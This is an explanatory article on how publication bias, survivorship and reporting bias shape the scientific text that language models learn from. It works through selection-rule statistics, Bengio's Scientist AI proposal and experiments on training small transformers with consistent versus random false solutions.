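# Publication bias and survivorship in the text that language models learn from

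## How does the written record come to favour success?

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish studies or not depending on their results. Statisticians have written about it since at least the 1950s, because someone who reads only journals sees the experiments that worked and misses many that did not. The problem now also concerns large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, which get most of their knowledge from text that people chose to write, publish and keep. Success also affects which texts are available outside journals. Archives hold the memoirs of founders whose companies survived, and libraries keep the books of writers who became famous. Models therefore learn from a non-random sample, and how much this damages their judgement is an open question.

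### Predicting text

A text predictor is a model trained on a large body of documents to predict what text comes next. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually follows, whether or not the document is right. Over a vast number of these corrections, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and a good deal of reasoning, because they all help it predict the text. Researchers call the result a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, but most of the assistant's information about medicine or politics comes from the earlier stage.

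A user gets an answer from a base model by writing the beginning of a document and letting the model continue it. Conditioning means choosing that beginning so that the model predicts a particular kind of document or author. For example, given a journal's name, a title and the word "Abstract", the model continues in the style of a journal article. People hope this will make answers more reliable, because journal articles contain fewer errors than forum posts and a distinguished chemist is right about chemistry more often than a layperson, so text in their style should be more accurate too. People also tell assistants to answer as a leading expert for this reason. But a continuation in the style of a journal article also reflects whatever determines which results get into journals.

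### The terms of a test

Suppose a political scientist wants to test the hypothesis that a letter giving the election date raises turnout. The researcher sends the letter to 1,000 people picked at random, sends nothing to another 1,000, and compares turnout in the two groups. The effect size is the magnitude of the difference, measured here in percentage points. Chance alone will produce some difference, so the researcher calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if the letter had no effect. The significance threshold is the cut-off for that probability, by convention 5%. It corresponds to an estimate about 1.96 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error. A positive result supports the hypothesis, which in a statistical study usually means crossing the threshold. A null result gives no statistically significant support to the hypothesis.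 It does not show that the letter is useless, because the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

Statistical power is the probability that a study crosses the threshold when the effect is real. With turnout near 50%, the standard error in the letter study is about 2.2 points, so the researcher needs a gap of about 4.4 points to reach significance. If the letter truly adds 2 points, a study of this size will reach significance about one time in seven. When it does find a significant gain, the estimate will be at least 4.4 points, more than double the true effect. Statisticians use the term "winner's curse" for the overstatement that results when an effect is reported only if the estimate is large.

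What readers see depends on one more quantity, the selection rule, which is the probability that somebody writes a result down and keeps it, given what the result was. Call that probability *s*₁ for positive results and *s*₀ for null ones. Then:

odds of a positive result in the record = odds among all studies done × (*s*₁ / *s*₀)

If six out of seven studies of the letter find no effect, and positive studies are ten times as likely to survive, the record will hold ten positive papers for every six null ones. Its readers will conclude that the letter usually works, and they will overestimate how well it works.

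### From plan to corpus

The letter study can disappear before it has any results. TESS (Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences) is a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults for researchers who win a competition. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed its applicants and found that about a quarter of those it rejected gave up their project. Results can't affect which projects are lost at this stage, because there are none yet, but the loss narrows the range of questions that get answered.

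Once the data are in, the researcher decides whether to write a paper. Leng and Leng recount in *Unintended Consequences* that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the "file drawer problem" in 1979, after the place where unsupportive results end up. These results are hard to count because unpublished work mostly leaves no trace. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, addressed this by using TESS, which keeps an archive of the studies it has run. They took all 249 studies from 2002 to 2012, searched for the resulting papers, wrote to the researchers behind more than 100 studies that they could not trace, and found out what happened to 221. They classified the results by the researchers' own account: strong if all or most hypotheses were supported, null if all or most failed, and mixed otherwise.

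| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up, unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Null | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |

Strong results were about three times as likely as null ones to be published. Poor quality is an unlikely explanation, since every study had passed peer review before it ran and TESS requires adequate statistical power. Most of the gap arose before any editor saw a manuscript. Franco and colleagues received detailed replies from 26 researchers who never wrote up their null results. Fifteen thought such a paper had no chance of being published, even where they found the result interesting, and nine had turned to other projects instead. Springer Nature's survey report *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* found similar pessimism. Among researchers who had null results they thought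 worth sharing but had not yet submitted them to a journal, 69% expected journals to be unlikely to accept such work.

The TESS data show little sign that journals themselves favoured strong results. Among the studies that researchers wrote up, 59% of the null ones and 64% of the strong ones were published, a difference well within chance. Moniz and colleagues repeated the exercise for applications made between late 2012 and early 2018. Journals had by then accepted 81% of the null papers that TESS researchers submitted and 82% of the significant ones. The share of null results that were never written up had fallen from 65% to 28%. The overall gap in publication had narrowed but was still large, with 46% of null studies published against 75% of significant ones. The 2025 version of *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* interprets the change as a sign that researchers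 have come to take null results more seriously. The two counts are not exactly comparable, since the later one had no "mixed" category and relied on a survey that about two thirds of applicants answered.

Editors may still favour positive results even when they accept null results at a similar rate. Authors who expect a rejection will submit only their most convincing null results, so an editor who accepts these as often as ordinary positive papers may be holding them to a higher standard.

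A published paper can also leave out its null results. Our political scientist may have measured turnout, donations and interest in politics, found an effect only on interest, and written only about that. Leng and Leng call this outcome reporting bias. Two of the TESS researchers whose experiments "didn't work out" went further. They later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

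Once published, positive articles collect about twice as many citations as negative ones. Leng and Leng take this finding from a 2017 review by Bram Duyx and colleagues, which pooled the research on citation bias. Leng and Leng also describe how the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the evidence for a claim about the protein β-amyloid in a muscle-wasting disease. Of ten early studies that had examined the claim directly, four supported it and six did not. Later papers cited these ten studies 214 times, and 94% of the citations went to the four supportive studies. Each sentence that cites a study adds to the training text, so a model's corpus contains far more about those four studies than about the other six.

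Finally, someone has to obtain the paper in machine-readable form. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, wanted the full text of 205 political science journals but obtained only 156, partly because they could not sign contracts with every publisher. Language model developers also have to deal with contracts and file formats. This filter affects which publishers and fields a model learns from, but it probably has little to do with what a study found.

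### Publication, survivorship and reporting bias

People often confuse three distortions that have different causes. Publication bias occurs when a study's result affects whether it is published. Leng and Leng give an early medical example from 1987, when Kay Dickersin and colleagues asked researchers about randomised trials they had worked on that were never published. The 156 who answered knew of 271 unpublished trials, about 26% of all those they had taken part in. Only 14% of the completed unpublished trials supported the theory under investigation, compared with 55% of the published ones.

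Survivorship bias is the error of judging only by the cases that lasted or succeeded, because the others left no record. According to Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, over 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical trials never reach approval. Most of these failures had looked promising in animals. Someone who studied only approved medicines might notice that all of them had looked promising in animals too, and conclude that such promise strongly predicts success. They could make this mistake even if no journal or author had held back results, because they lack the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in the whole class of cases, including the unrecorded ones.

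Reporting bias is the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens. Briggs and colleagues recorded which countries each article in their collection covered. The United States has 56 times the population of Denmark but appears in only 5.2 times as many articles. India has 4.3 times the population of the United States, but the United States appears in 3.8 times as many articles as India. Even if all these articles are accurate, a reader who judged how much politics happens in a country by how much is written about it would be badly wrong.

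### How strong is the filter?

Rosenthal wanted to bound the damage from unpublished studies without having to find them. In his worst case, the published literature consists of the 5% of studies that reach significance by luck, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. To measure how far a real literature was from this case, he asked how many hidden studies it would take to make the published finding lose significance. Write *z* for a study's estimate divided by its standard error. If *K* published studies have *z*-values that add up to *S*, and *X* hidden studies have *z*-values that average zero, the pooled *z* is *S* / √(*K* + *X*). This drops below the threshold (1.645 if only effects in the predicted direction count) once *X* exceeds *S*² / 2.706 − *K*. For ten studies with a *z* of 2 each, that takes about 138 hidden studies. The course notes *File Drawer Effect* quote Rosenthal's "cheering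 lesson" that a large enough body of studies, or a strong enough average result, rules out the file drawer as the explanation.

Rosenthal's method can make published results look more secure than they are. Parapsychologists used it to calculate that 2,414 unpublished studies would have to exist to cancel one set of their results, and argued that so small a field could never have produced that many. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* describes this argument and the reply by the astrophysicist Jeffrey Scargle, who pointed out that hidden studies do not average zero if the decision to hide them depended on their results. A small calculation supports him. If researchers run 2,000 tests of a false hypothesis, about 100 will pass the threshold by luck, with an average *z* of about 2.06. By Rosenthal's formula, it would take some 15,600 hidden studies to cancel those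 100. The 1,900 that are actually hidden cancel them completely, because without the lucky results their average is slightly below zero.

Daniele Fanelli, who studies bias in science, examined over 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 whose authors said they had tested a hypothesis, for *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2012). The share reporting support for the hypothesis rose from 70% to 86%. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, which gives those percentages, adds that the absolute number of negative papers did not fall. Fanelli thought that research might be getting less pioneering, or that scientists might be getting less objective in how they produce and publish results.

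The share of positive papers does not show which of these explanations is right, and does not by itself measure bias, because researchers may simply choose hypotheses that they expect to hold. Imagine a cautious field in which 90% of the hypotheses are true, studies have 95% power, and journals print everything. Its papers will be 86% positive. In a speculative field with 20% true hypotheses and 50% power, only 14% of studies come out positive, but its journals will also be 86% positive if positive studies are about 38 times as likely to reach print. *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010) explains that a paper's chance of a positive result depends on whether the hypothesis is true, how rigorously the researchers test it, and how much power they have. In its sample of 2,434 papers, the positive share ran from 70% in space science to 92% in psychology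 and psychiatry. Fanelli noted that power alone should have produced the opposite pattern, since it is typically low in the behavioural sciences and high in the physical ones. Something else must therefore raise the figure for psychology, but the share of positive papers does not show how much of that figure is due to selection.

Briggs and colleagues tried to close that gap by combining a count with an estimate of power. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to classify 101,475 political science articles published since 2010. In an earlier trial, it had identified the relevant features more reliably than trained graduate students. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract and 18% reported at least one null result. Just 1.7% reported only null results.

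To say how many there ought to be, they took an earlier estimate that the average test in the discipline has 25% power, and assumed, generously, that three quarters of the hypotheses are true. The chance that a test comes out null is then

1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

If each of a study's five independent tests has an 80% chance of being null, all five will be null about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For that share to fall to the 1.7% found in the journals, a study with no significant result can have only about a 4% chance of producing a published abstract that mentions a null result, assuming that a study with at least one significant result always gets one into print. When a study does have a significant result, each of its null results has about a 5% chance of being mentioned in the abstract. Briggs and colleagues estimate that significant results have a 10- to 100-fold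 advantage across the range of assumptions they tried.

That is far above the threefold advantage in TESS, partly because the two figures count different things. The TESS figure compares what happened to whole studies, while the political science figure covers everything that can remove a null result before it reaches an abstract, including tests that authors dropped from their papers and data that they reanalysed until something turned significant. TESS is also unusual because it requires decent power, only 22% of its studies came out null, and people who have won a competition for their data have more reason than most to publish. The larger figure depends heavily on the power estimate, though. If the tests that matter most to authors are better powered than the average test, fewer null results ever existed and the filter is weaker than it looks. Briggs and colleagues partly allowed for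 this. Even with 50% power and half of all hypotheses true, about 70% of tests should come out null, and the share in print is far lower.

The share of statistical articles whose abstracts reported only null results barely changed, from 1.8% in 2010–2014 to 1.7% in 2020–2024. It was higher (6.3%) where researchers had registered their plans in advance, perhaps because these researchers are also more willing to report failures. Registered reports target the preference for positive results more directly, because journals accept them based on the plan, before anyone knows the results.

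About 46 of these abstracts report only significant results for every one that reports only null results. A text predictor trained on them that matched those proportions would nearly always continue a typical abstract by writing that the hypothesis held. Lee argues that models trained on such a literature, in machine learning or other fields, learn to predict that most experiments succeed, and so lose calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true. Lee offers no data for this and does not address the fact that the same model also learns from trial registries, retraction notices and articles about publication bias. It could in principle write the abstract that a journal would print, yet give a much lower success rate when asked directly how often such experiments work.

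## Can a perfect predictor of biased documents hold unbiased beliefs about the world?

An ideal text predictor, with unlimited computing power, would draw every conclusion its training documents support. Its beliefs, in the sense used here, are the probabilities it would assign to statements about the world. It can correct for a bias, such as that of the journals, if the documents contain enough information about how the bias arose. Published science contains a good deal of this information, but many kinds of failure leave none.

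### From the world to the record and back

The probability that a document reports X can be very different from the probability that X is true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their tests have 80% power, and a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of giving a positive result. They will get 80 positive results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the 900 false ones, so 64% of their positive results will be right. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* works through these numbers. Colquhoun (2014) also used them, in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, to warn that far more than 5% of positive results can be wrong.

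If journals print every positive result and a tenth of the null ones, they print about 87 of the 875 null results and about 212 papers in all. Positive results then make up 59% of the papers, though they were 12.5% of the studies. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) uses the same rule to illustrate its theory.

In general, write *f*(*x*) for the share of all studies that have result *x*, *s*(*x*) for the selection rule, and *g*(*x*) for the share of papers that report it. Then:

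*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) *s*(*x*) / Σ *f*(*x*′) *s*(*x*′)

The sum runs over all possible results. It equals the share of studies that reach print at all (about 21% here), and dividing by it makes the shares of papers add up to one. For positive results this gives 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.875 × 0.1) = 0.59. Anyone who knows *s* can run the equation backwards:

*f*(*x*) = [*g*(*x*) / *s*(*x*)] / Σ [*g*(*x*′) / *s*(*x*′)]

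In the example, this means counting each null paper ten times, which restores the 875 null results and the 12.5%. Statisticians call the method inverse probability weighting. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (2021) applies it to medical research, with weights from clinical trial registries.

Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a claim in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a positive paper is right. With *s*₁ for the publication rate of positive results:

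P(true | positive paper) = (0.10 × 0.80 × *s*₁) / (0.10 × 0.80 × *s*₁ + 0.90 × 0.05 × *s*₁) = 0.64

The publication rate cancels out because editors publish true and false positives at the same rate. Selection misleads readers here about the base rate, the 10% of hypotheses that are true. A reader who mistook 59% for the success rate of all studies would infer a base rate of 72% and expect 98% of positive papers to be right.

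Selection has a more direct effect when several papers test the same claim. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson et al., 2016) models a community that repeatedly tests one claim while its readers see only the published results. With the rates above, 98% of published tests of a true claim are positive. For a false claim the figure is 34%, because most of the null results that would contradict it are never published. A positive paper is therefore only 2.8 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Without selection this likelihood ratio would be 16. A null paper is 27 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, compared with about 5 times without selection, because true claims rarely produce published null results.

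Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before four positive papers and one null paper appear. A reader who ignores selection will then be 99.9% sure of the claim, while a reader who knows the publication rates will put it at 21%. In this model, a single positive paper raises the probability only to 24%. The earlier figure of 64% assumed one study per hypothesis, whereas here there may be an unknown number of unpublished failures for each published success.

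The same reasoning applies whenever someone chooses what to reveal. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. If the host must always open an unpicked door with a goat, door 2 now has a two-thirds chance of hiding the car. This is because he has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but could just as well have opened door 2 if the car is behind door 1. Crossing out door 3 and giving the other two even chances would ignore this difference. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) explains that crossing out the excluded cases works only when the message is equally likely in every case that fits it. Otherwise the reader has to model the protocol, which in the puzzle is what the host would have revealed in each situation, and in journals is the selection rule.

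### Different fields, same papers

Counting papers does not reveal the selection rule. The table compares three imaginary fields whose tests all have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. Each field publishes 125 positive papers and about 87 null papers.

| Studies done | True hypotheses | Null results that reach print | Positive papers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 10 | 64% |
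| 212 | 152 | All | 98% |
| 2,500 | 0 | 1 in 27 | 0% |

Researchers in the 212-study field choose their hypotheses well and publish everything, while every positive paper in the 2,500-study field is a fluke. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, a published reply to Colquhoun, addresses the same uncertainty about the base rate. It disputes the assumption that only 10% of scientists' hypotheses are true, and calculates that if at least 55% are true, no more than about 5% of positive results will be false.

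Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. The base rate is not identifiable from counts of positive and null papers. A text predictor trained only on these counts would predict the next paper equally well whichever field it assumed, so training would not change the probabilities it started with. If it initially gave equal probability to the 1,000-study field and the 212-study field, it would give a positive paper an 81% chance of being right, however many papers it was trained on.

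### Traces of the missing studies

Besides reporting a positive or null result, most papers give a *p*-value, the probability that researchers compare with the 5% threshold. For a false hypothesis, all *p*-values are equally likely, so a fifth of the significant results fall below 0.01. For a true hypothesis tested with 80% power, about 74% of the significant results do. The 1,000-study field would therefore have about 68 positive papers with *p*-values below 0.01, the 212-study field about 90, and the 2,500-study field only 25.

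Selection for significant results also changes the distribution of published *z*-values. Andrews and Kasy show that without selection, the *z*-values of a large literature form a smooth curve, because chance error blurs any sharp edge in the true effects. If journals favour results with a *z* above 1.96, the curve jumps there, and the size of the jump gives the ratio of the publication rates above and below the threshold. In the 1,000-study field, papers just above the threshold would be ten times as common as papers just below it. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024) generalises this to any break or kink in the curve.

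Andrews and Kasy also use replications, which repeat a published study on new subjects. Without selection, as many results should lose significance when repeated as gain it. If researchers repeated every paper from the 212-study field, about 27 positive results would turn null and 27 null results would turn positive. In the 1,000-study field, 59 positive results would turn null and 6 null results would turn positive, and the ratio again gives the factor of ten.

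When Andrews and Kasy applied this method to replications in experimental economics and psychology, they estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Analyzing the original papers alone gave a similar estimate. In research on minimum wages, results showing a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Studies of mass deworming may have been more likely to enter the literature if they found no significant effect on children's weight, but that estimate was noisy enough to be consistent with no selection. A predictor therefore has to learn the selection rule separately for each literature.

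These methods depend on assumptions about the form of the rule. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) tests a standard correction on simulated studies. The correction assumes that publication rates change in steps at significance thresholds, and it worked well when the simulation randomly dropped half of the nonsignificant results. In another simulation, where the chance of publication rose gradually with a study's power, publication bias inflated the average effect to 0.13 standard deviations, and the correction moved it further from the truth, to 0.17. An ideal predictor would consider many possible rules to avoid committing to a wrong one, but it would then often have to accept a wide range of answers. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) similarly calculates how far a result could be off under a whole class of rules, because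 human analysts can seldom tell which one is correct.

Registries give more direct evidence, because they list studies that may never appear in a journal. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 positive trials, 37 appeared as positive papers. Of the 24 negative trials, only three appeared as negative papers, and another five appeared as positive ones. A predictor trained on both the registry and the journals could estimate the selection rule from the difference between them. It could also estimate how many trials had taken place, which the published results do not show. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) notes that its model cannot determine the baseline publication rate without registry data.

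Scientists also write about publication bias, and a model has to represent this filter to predict the articles that report the TESS counts or the estimates for political science. One accurate sentence about the filter would be enough to choose a row in the table. But the published estimates vary widely, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. For a field with 125 positive and 87 null papers, a threefold publication advantage for positive results implies that 90% of the positive papers are right, a tenfold advantage 64%, and a twentyfold advantage 27%.

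Later documents also provide evidence. Suppose each hypothesis says that a compound treats a disease. At most 80 of the 125 promising papers from the 1,000-study field could lead to an effective drug, compared with 122 from the 212-study field. People write prescribing guides, patient leaflets and news reports about approved drugs, so a compound that stops appearing in text after an enthusiastic first paper probably was not approved. This evidence is weaker than a registry, because companies also drop drugs for safety or commercial reasons.

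### What stays unrecoverable

Published results alone can't show how many studies went unpublished. Andrews and Kasy show that selection is identifiable only "up to scale". If researchers ran 2,000 studies instead of 1,000, and journals published half as large a share of both positive and null results, the published papers would look the same. This ambiguity doesn't prevent estimating how often the researchers' hypotheses were true.

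The problem is more serious when selection depends on the truth itself. Suppose researchers run informal pilot tests and quietly drop half of their false hypotheses before doing a proper study. The 900 false hypotheses then produce the same papers, with the same *p*-values and replication results, as 450 would if researchers dropped none. Andrews and Kasy prove more generally that when publication depends on the true effect as well as the reported result, a change in the publication rule can exactly offset a change in the share of true effects. Readers can still work out how reliable the published papers are, but not how often hypotheses of this kind are true.

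Even when no failures are published, a reader can estimate how many there were if a good theory connects them to the successes. Suppose journals published none of the null results from the 1,000-study field. About 68 of the 125 positive papers would still have *p*-values below 0.01. If all tests have the stated power and false positive rate, only a mixture of 100 true and 900 false hypotheses produces these numbers. The theory of chance error therefore lets the reader infer the 875 unpublished studies. There is no comparable theory for a successful founder's memoir, which looks the same whether ten similar companies failed or a thousand. When the publication rate for failures is zero, any number of failures produces zero documents, so the predictor can't estimate that number by dividing the document count by the publication rate.

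A predictor that doesn't know the reporting rule can fall back on its starting assumptions or prepare for the worst case. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) treats the second option as a game between a contestant and a quizmaster who may choose the least helpful reporting rule. The contestant picks the probabilities that limit the expected loss whatever the rule is. This protects against a very bad guess but does not recover the base rate.

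### Why correct beliefs still produce a biased paper

Suppose the traces are good enough that the predictor has every rate in the 1,000-study field right. It will still report a positive result 59% of the time when asked to continue an abstract from one of the field's journals, because 59% of those abstracts do. A model that wrote positive abstracts only 12.5% of the time would be worse at predicting text.

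This holds even for hypotheses that the predictor rates as certainly false. Of the roughly 130 papers on false hypotheses in this field, 45 report positive results. If a user asks the predictor to continue a paper on a hypothesis that later work has refuted, about a third of its continuations will therefore report support for the hypothesis, because the user has asked for a probable document.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument about calibration, using the example of the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", which might appear in the training data. A model can be perfectly calibrated about how often people write this sentence, but that doesn't show whether the sentence is true. A user might try to get closer to the model's beliefs by asking it to continue a registry entry or a sceptical review, but people write and select these documents too,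 by different rules. Researchers call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it has inferred even when its training data would not contain that answer.

### Recording who said what

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training an AI to estimate directly whether statements are true, a design they call Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it. Their main aim is safety, because they worry that models that imitate people will also pick up human goals, but the design is also directly relevant to biased documents.

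*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes an approach that starts with epistemic contextualization, which sorts all training records into two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else, even the claims in scientific papers, becomes a "communication act", a record that a particular source asserted something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes the true statement that the society's website claimed this in 2025.

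The system treats the truth of each claim as a latent variable, one that is not observed directly but may help explain the data. A component called the Explainer proposes possible reasons why a source asserted X. These must include "X is true", and the predictor must give that reason a probability. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the model need not believe the Earth is flat even if many people say so. Given everything else in the data, a group's shared false beliefs may be a better explanation. Users can then ask about the world without asking what anyone would write. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is a probability of 0.05.

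The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from combining all the records with a broad initial distribution over causal models of the world. Bengio and colleagues expect this posterior to explain the records mostly through facts about the world. If a compound has some property, that one fact accounts for statements by many sources in many contexts, whereas a model only of what people say would have to explain each statement separately. They argue that with enough computing power, the predictor will approach the posterior and will almost never assign near-certainty to a claim when the posterior does not. The predictor may still fail to reveal some of what it has inferred.

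Bengio and colleagues' argument requires at least one of the candidate causal models to be correct. The predictor must also understand factual statements as intended, even on subjects where it has seen almost nothing but communication acts, and its training must bring it close to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask. They present two of their premises, that facts play an explanatory role and that the predictor understands statements correctly, as ones that experiments should check. They suggest comparing the system's answers about a claim with its answers about who asserted it as one test. They define accuracy as closeness to the posterior, which can itself be wrong if the data are insufficient.

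Publication bias can make the data insufficient even if every published statement is true. All 212 papers from the 1,000-study field could report their own results correctly, and the other 788 studies would still be missing. Relabelling the papers as communication acts keeps the system from accepting a claim just because a journal published it, but it does not supply the missing results. Entering the published measurements as facts would not supply them either.

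The design allows for a correction. The statement "Journals print positive results ten times as readily as null ones" would explain thousands of records, so an exact posterior should take it into account. But the Explainer only has to include the truth of the claim, and it samples a small set of other explanations. If it leaves out the selection rule, the predictor can make the same mistake as the reader who was 99.9% sure after five papers.

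Bengio and colleagues do not discuss publication bias or results that nobody wrote down. Their mathematics includes variables that determine which statement enters the dataset at each step, but it treats these variables as exogenous, meaning that the causal model does not include their causes. Under publication bias, a study's result helps determine whether it enters the dataset. The framework could represent this influence one step earlier, by treating whether a journal printed a result as a fact about the world with its own causes. However, the dataset contains only statements observed to be true, so a study that left no document has no entry.

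The safety theorems also assume that the data are informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, it comes to reveal as much about the world's causal structure as all observable statements together would. That may be reasonable for trials with a public registry. For ideas that researchers abandoned after an unrecorded pilot test, the problem is that the evidence may be missing from the data, which the assumption rules out. The theorems do not establish whether a real, finite dataset contains enough information to judge a particular danger.

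*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no amount of data can separate causation from selection bias unless the system makes causal assumptions or acts on the world. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. Research on journals partly supports both positions. Andrews and Kasy can recover a selection rule from existing papers, but only by assuming, among other things, that a study's sample size is unrelated to the size of the effect it investigates. Where no such assumption is credible, someone has to collect new evidence. Bengio compares the predictor to a theoretical scientist who plans no experiments, and the 2026 design leaves searches and other information gathering to separate software or people. They could check a registry or commission a replication, and the predictor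 could then update on what they found.

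## What do trained models actually do with false or lopsided text?

An ideal predictor would use every trace that missing studies leave. Real models have limited capacity and are trained only to predict text, so it takes experiments to find out how well they separate true claims from false ones. Several researchers have trained models on text with controlled errors. In the most careful of these experiments, models slightly favoured correct answers over scattered mistakes, but generally not over mistakes that followed a consistent rule.

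### When every problem has two answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, each wrong solution contained a random error, such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. Right and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format, so neither frequency nor style could give the right ones an advantage.

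Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, and calculated how much of the probability went to the correct one:

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false)]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 59% against random errors.

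Researchers usually compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, which makes the model's preference for the correct answer look larger. Suppose half the solutions in the training text are correct, the other half each contain one of ten equally common errors, and the model can't predict which error will appear. If it matches the training frequencies, it will give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any single wrong one, although the model has no preference for the truth. The table shows how much this matters. Its pairwise column gives the percentage of problems on which the model rated the correct solution as more probable than the one error in the corpus.

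| Parameters | Share against all possible random errors | Share against the one error in the corpus | Pairwise test | Share against a coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the pairwise test puts the correct answer 37 points above chance, about four times the true excess of 9 points. The smaller models score below 50% on the full measure partly because they gave some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. Even on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave such solutions about 36% of the probability. Its low score is therefore not evidence of a preference for either falsehood or truth. On a second corpus with a different design, correct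 answers had the advantage from 12 million parameters, reaching 59.4% at 86 million.

Correct solutions had no advantage at any size over solutions that followed the coherent false rules. The scores fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter text a higher probability. Where the lengths matched, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Scores for larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, also stayed close to 50%. Krestnikov found the same on Wikipedia paragraphs after replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models gave the original a higher probability in only 46–49% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has just one false version.

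Models did find one consistent false rule less probable than the correct solution. The rule added a fixed number to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. At 86 million parameters, the model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the probability when compared with this rule, and that share stayed above 50% at every model size. Krestnikov has no measured explanation, so it remains unclear which properties make a false rule competitive with the correct one.

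Another experiment tested whether the predictability of errors matters. Each wrong answer was off by one of ten fixed amounts, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was about 44%, compared with about 56% when the model could not predict the error. The correct answer still beat the wrong answer that the rule selected, and the lower share may partly reflect weaker arithmetic. Krestnikov had suspected that models favour truth because a correct theory takes less information to store than a mass of unrelated errors. Two experiments designed to confirm this did not, and Krestnikov now treats compression only as a possible interpretation.

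The type of error also affected what the models wrote. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 53% of 500 test problems, compared with 36% for those trained with coherent errors. Some of this gap may be because random errors spread probability across many different wrong answers, so the correct answer can become the most likely one without becoming more probable.

### The errors that selection leaves behind

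Publication bias resembles the coherent condition in that the errors lean in the same direction, a pattern a model can learn. If journals print only the significant gains from the turnout letter, every published estimate will be too high, even though the error in each study is due to chance. Krestnikov's results give little reason to expect that training alone would filter out this pattern.

But these experiments tested how models handle contradictory text, whereas publication bias leaves text out. Half of the solutions in Krestnikov's main corpora are correct, and the experiments test whether a model favours them over the incorrect ones. If nobody writes up the null results on the letter, nothing in the corpus contradicts the positive papers, so even a model that strongly preferred true statements to conflicting false ones would have nothing to choose between.

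Unlike the mathematical corpora, real ones also contain text about the filter. Ordinary training rewards a model for using this text to predict the next paper, but not separately for using it to discount the paper's claims. For a closer test, researchers could simulate a scientific literature, make a copy with most of the null results deleted, and train a model on each version. They could then ask both models how often the hypotheses were true, and check whether adding documents that describe the deletion brings the answers closer together.

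### Learning whom to believe

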